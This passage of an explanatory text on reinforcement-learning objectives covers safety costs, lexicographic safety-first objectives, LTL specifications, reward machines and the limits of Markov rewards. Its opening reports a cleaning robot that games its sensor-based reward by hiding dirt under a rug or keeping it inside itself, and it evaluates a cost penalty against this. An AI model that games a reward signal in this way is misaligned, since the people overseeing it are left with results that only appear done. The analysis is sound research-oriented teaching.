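Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each patch the robot covers, and 1 if the episode ends while it is still carrying dirt. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has ended up in the bin, under a rug or inside the robot, so

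gain in sensor score = patches delivered + cost

A strict cap of K on the cost would therefore guarantee that deliveries fall short of the sensor gain by at most K. Osei did not train an agent with such a cap, but subtracted twice the cost from the reward:

| Final policy | Trained on the sensor reward | Trained with the cost as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
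| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The robot trained with the cost stopped hiding dirt, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the cost. That robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the robot without the cost. The multiplier stayed at 2 throughout, so the cost acted as a fixed penalty.

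Osei writes that the final policy never abandoned dirt, but its cost of 1 means it ended the episode with one undelivered patch. Discounting may explain the undelivered patch, because with γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 at least 14 steps away weighs less than the immediate reward of 1 for picking up dirt. The figures for the other robot are also slightly inconsistent. The sensor score starts at 20, so a score of 23 implies three missing patches, but the cost accounts for two.

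Osei trained and tested both robots on a single layout. The cost covers only two ways to fool the sensor, hiding dirt and failing to deliver it, so a robot that found a third would incur no cost for using it.

### Avoid failure first, then seek success

A designer who has no particular failure rate in mind can rank the two aims instead. Under a *lexicographic* objective, named after the way dictionaries order words, the policy with the lowest probability of failure is best, and the return only breaks ties. For the two routes at γ = 0.99, the objectives lead to these choices:

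| Objective | Robot's choice |
|---|---|
| Summed reward, P = 1 | Fast route |
| Summed reward, P = 10 | Slow route |
| Failure limit of 2 percent | Fast route 40 percent of the time |
| Avoid failure first | Slow route |

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive this objective from an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, a gamble with any chance of a particular catastrophic outcome is worse than every gamble without that chance. Two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward given safety, can represent these preferences, but no single number can.

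They also show that, under mild conditions, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. In constrained problems, however, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state.

Under this objective, no amount of reward can justify even a tiny increase in risk. The robot would choose the slow route even if it took a million steps and the fast route failed only once in a billion runs. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the objective suits only tasks whose aims cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. The objective also does not create a safety margin. In the windless corridor, every cell is equally safe, so an agent that gets more reward towards the left still settles beside the failure cell.

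*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for learning such policies. One keeps separate value estimates for safety and the task. In each state, it discards every action whose safety value is more than a tolerance τ below the best, then picks the remaining action with the highest task value.

The designer does not have to know in advance what level of safety is possible, as they would to set a sensible limit. But the method is guaranteed to find the right policy only if τ is smaller than every real difference between the values of two actions, which the designer cannot check beforehand. Otherwise the loss in the safety objective can reach τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 can therefore increase the discounted failure risk by up to ten percentage points. The agent may also fail while it is learning.

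### Reach the goal and never enter the pit

A designer can also describe success and failure in a single statement about the agent's whole path. *Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, is a formal language that engineers first used to check the behaviour of computer systems. It has an operator F for "eventually" and an operator G for "always". With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the instruction to reach the goal and never enter the pit becomes

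F goal ∧ G ¬pit

Every path either satisfies this formula or violates it, and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it. The slow route succeeds with probability 1 and the fast one with probability 0.95, so the slow route is better. The designer does not have to choose a success reward, a failure penalty or a discount factor.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write pole balancing as G up, meaning that the pole always stays up. They write the task of swinging up a hanging pendulum and balancing it as F G up, meaning that the pole eventually comes up and then stays up forever. The designer still has to define "up" narrowly to rule out a pole that swings within its limits.

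To train an agent on a formula, software converts it into an *automaton*, a small set of states that records progress through the task. The formula for the goal and the pit needs three:

| Automaton state | If the agent reaches the goal | If the agent enters the pit |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Move to Reached | Move to Failed |
| Reached | Stay in Reached | Move to Failed |
| Failed | Stay in Failed | Stay in Failed |

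At every step, a labelling function indicates whether the agent is at the goal or in the pit, and the automaton changes state based on that label. The agent receives the automaton's state along with its own, because the best action on a square may depend on whether the agent has already visited the goal.

If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can receive a reward of 1 when the automaton moves from Searching to Reached. Without discounting, this is the same reward as in the reactor-shutdown example, so the expected return is the probability of satisfying the formula and the pit needs no penalty.

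If the episode continues after arrival, rewarding the agent on arrival is too early, since it could collect the reward and then walk into the pit. One solution is to give a reward of 1 − γ on every step spent in Reached. An agent that arrives at step T and stays out of the pit forever has a return of γᵀ⁻¹. If it falls in later, at step S, the return is γᵀ⁻¹ − γˢ⁻¹. As γ approaches 1, these returns approach 1 and 0, the values the formula gives the two paths.

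### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) proposes automata of this kind as a general way to write rewards. A *reward machine* can describe sequences, loops and conditions. For example, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses one that gives a reward of 1 after an agent has reached a red triangle, then a green object, and then a blue object that is not a triangle.

Most learning algorithms receive only the rewards, but a reward machine also gives the agent the task's structure, so the agent can learn more from each step. For example, when a robot crosses a square while searching for the goal, it can also work out what reward the same move would have earned if it had already reached the goal, and update its estimates for both stages.

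Recent work tries to produce these machines automatically. *ARM-FM* (2025) generates them with foundation models, while *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from a written task description and links the machine to images. These systems still need a reliable labelling function. If the code misidentifies a hallucinated creature as the Oracle, as it did in NetHack, the machine will still give the reward.

### Tasks that no reward on single states can express

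The automaton gives the agent a memory of what has happened. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and not on this history, cannot express some tasks.

One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. To make all four optimal, a reward has to make every direction equally good in the squares these policies visit, but then it cannot rule out policies that go left in one square and up in the next. If the agent could remember its first move, the designer could penalise any change of direction.

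Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment, or reports that none exists. They tried it on Russell and Norvig's grid with a slip probability of 35 percent. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the −1 exit, they only make moves that cannot slip into it.

The algorithm found a reward that made exactly these policies optimal, and an agent trained on it soon learned one of them. The usual rewards of +1 and −1 led to a slightly different policy. A single reward can therefore express caution near failure, but calculating it requires knowing every transition probability. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

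Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that one reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. A single reward therefore can't express lexicographic objectives or limits on expected cost, except in trivial cases.

*Modal* tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot may be required to always be *able* to return to its starting point, even if it never goes back. An ordinary reward typically cannot express this requirement either.

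Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. If the designer only wants to make one particular deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward always exists. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) adds that several rewards together can describe any set of acceptable deterministic policies, including sets that no single reward can describe.

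### No guarantee from a finite amount of experience

Writing a task in logic does not make it learnable. Yang and colleagues consider an agent with two actions. One leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, each with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent does not know which is which.

An agent that always chooses the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Until the agent has seen one of the rare moves, however, it can only guess. To have at least a 1 − δ chance of learning a nearly optimal policy, it needs at least

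log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

steps of experience. For a 90 percent chance, this is about 160 steps when p = 0.01, 1,600 when p = 0.001 and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and could be smaller still, no fixed amount of training is enough for every environment.

The theorem covers every formula whose truth can depend on an unlimited number of steps, including "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the pit". An undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal has the same problem, because maximising it also means maximising the probability of eventually reaching the goal.

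A deadline restores the guarantee. "Reach the goal within 500 steps without entering the pit" is learnable because whether the agent has succeeded is always known by step 500. Discounting also makes learning easier by reducing the weight of distant events, but it can again make the agent prefer a fast, risky route.

Other researchers assume more about the environment or prove weaker guarantees. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) assumes that the designer knows a lower bound on the probability of every possible move. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that its algorithm converges to the policy most likely to satisfy a formula, but the designer cannot tell from convergence alone when to stop training.

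Whether LTL formulas can be translated into rewards also depends on the choice of return. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) recounts a proof that no robust translation turns every LTL formula into discounted rewards while preserving the best policies. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that a translation exists if the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step. For a subclass of formulas, the 2025 paper develops an algorithm that learns directly from such averages.

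### The case for a single reward

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prefer to choose a better failure penalty, and object that constraints give the designer more to specify. A cost function can be as hard to write as a reward, and a state missing from the failure region will also be missing from the cost. The designer must also choose a limit on the cost, and algorithms do not always stay within it, as the collisions in the group's Safety Gym tests showed.

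A limit is easier to choose than a penalty only if the designer knows an acceptable failure rate. If a company instead knows that a broken robot costs as much as 50 deliveries earn, a summed reward with P = 50R describes the company's interests directly. A limit of 2 percent could forbid a risk worth taking on a valuable delivery, or let the robot take risks up to the limit for very little gain.

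Some limits also fit into a single reward if the agent keeps track of more information. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the agent's state and penalises every path that exceeds the limit. This suits a fuel allowance, which the robot can track during a trip, but it suits a failure rate less well because a single crash already exceeds a limit of 0.02. With a large enough penalty, the robot would always take the slow route, even though the limit allows a 2 percent failure rate.
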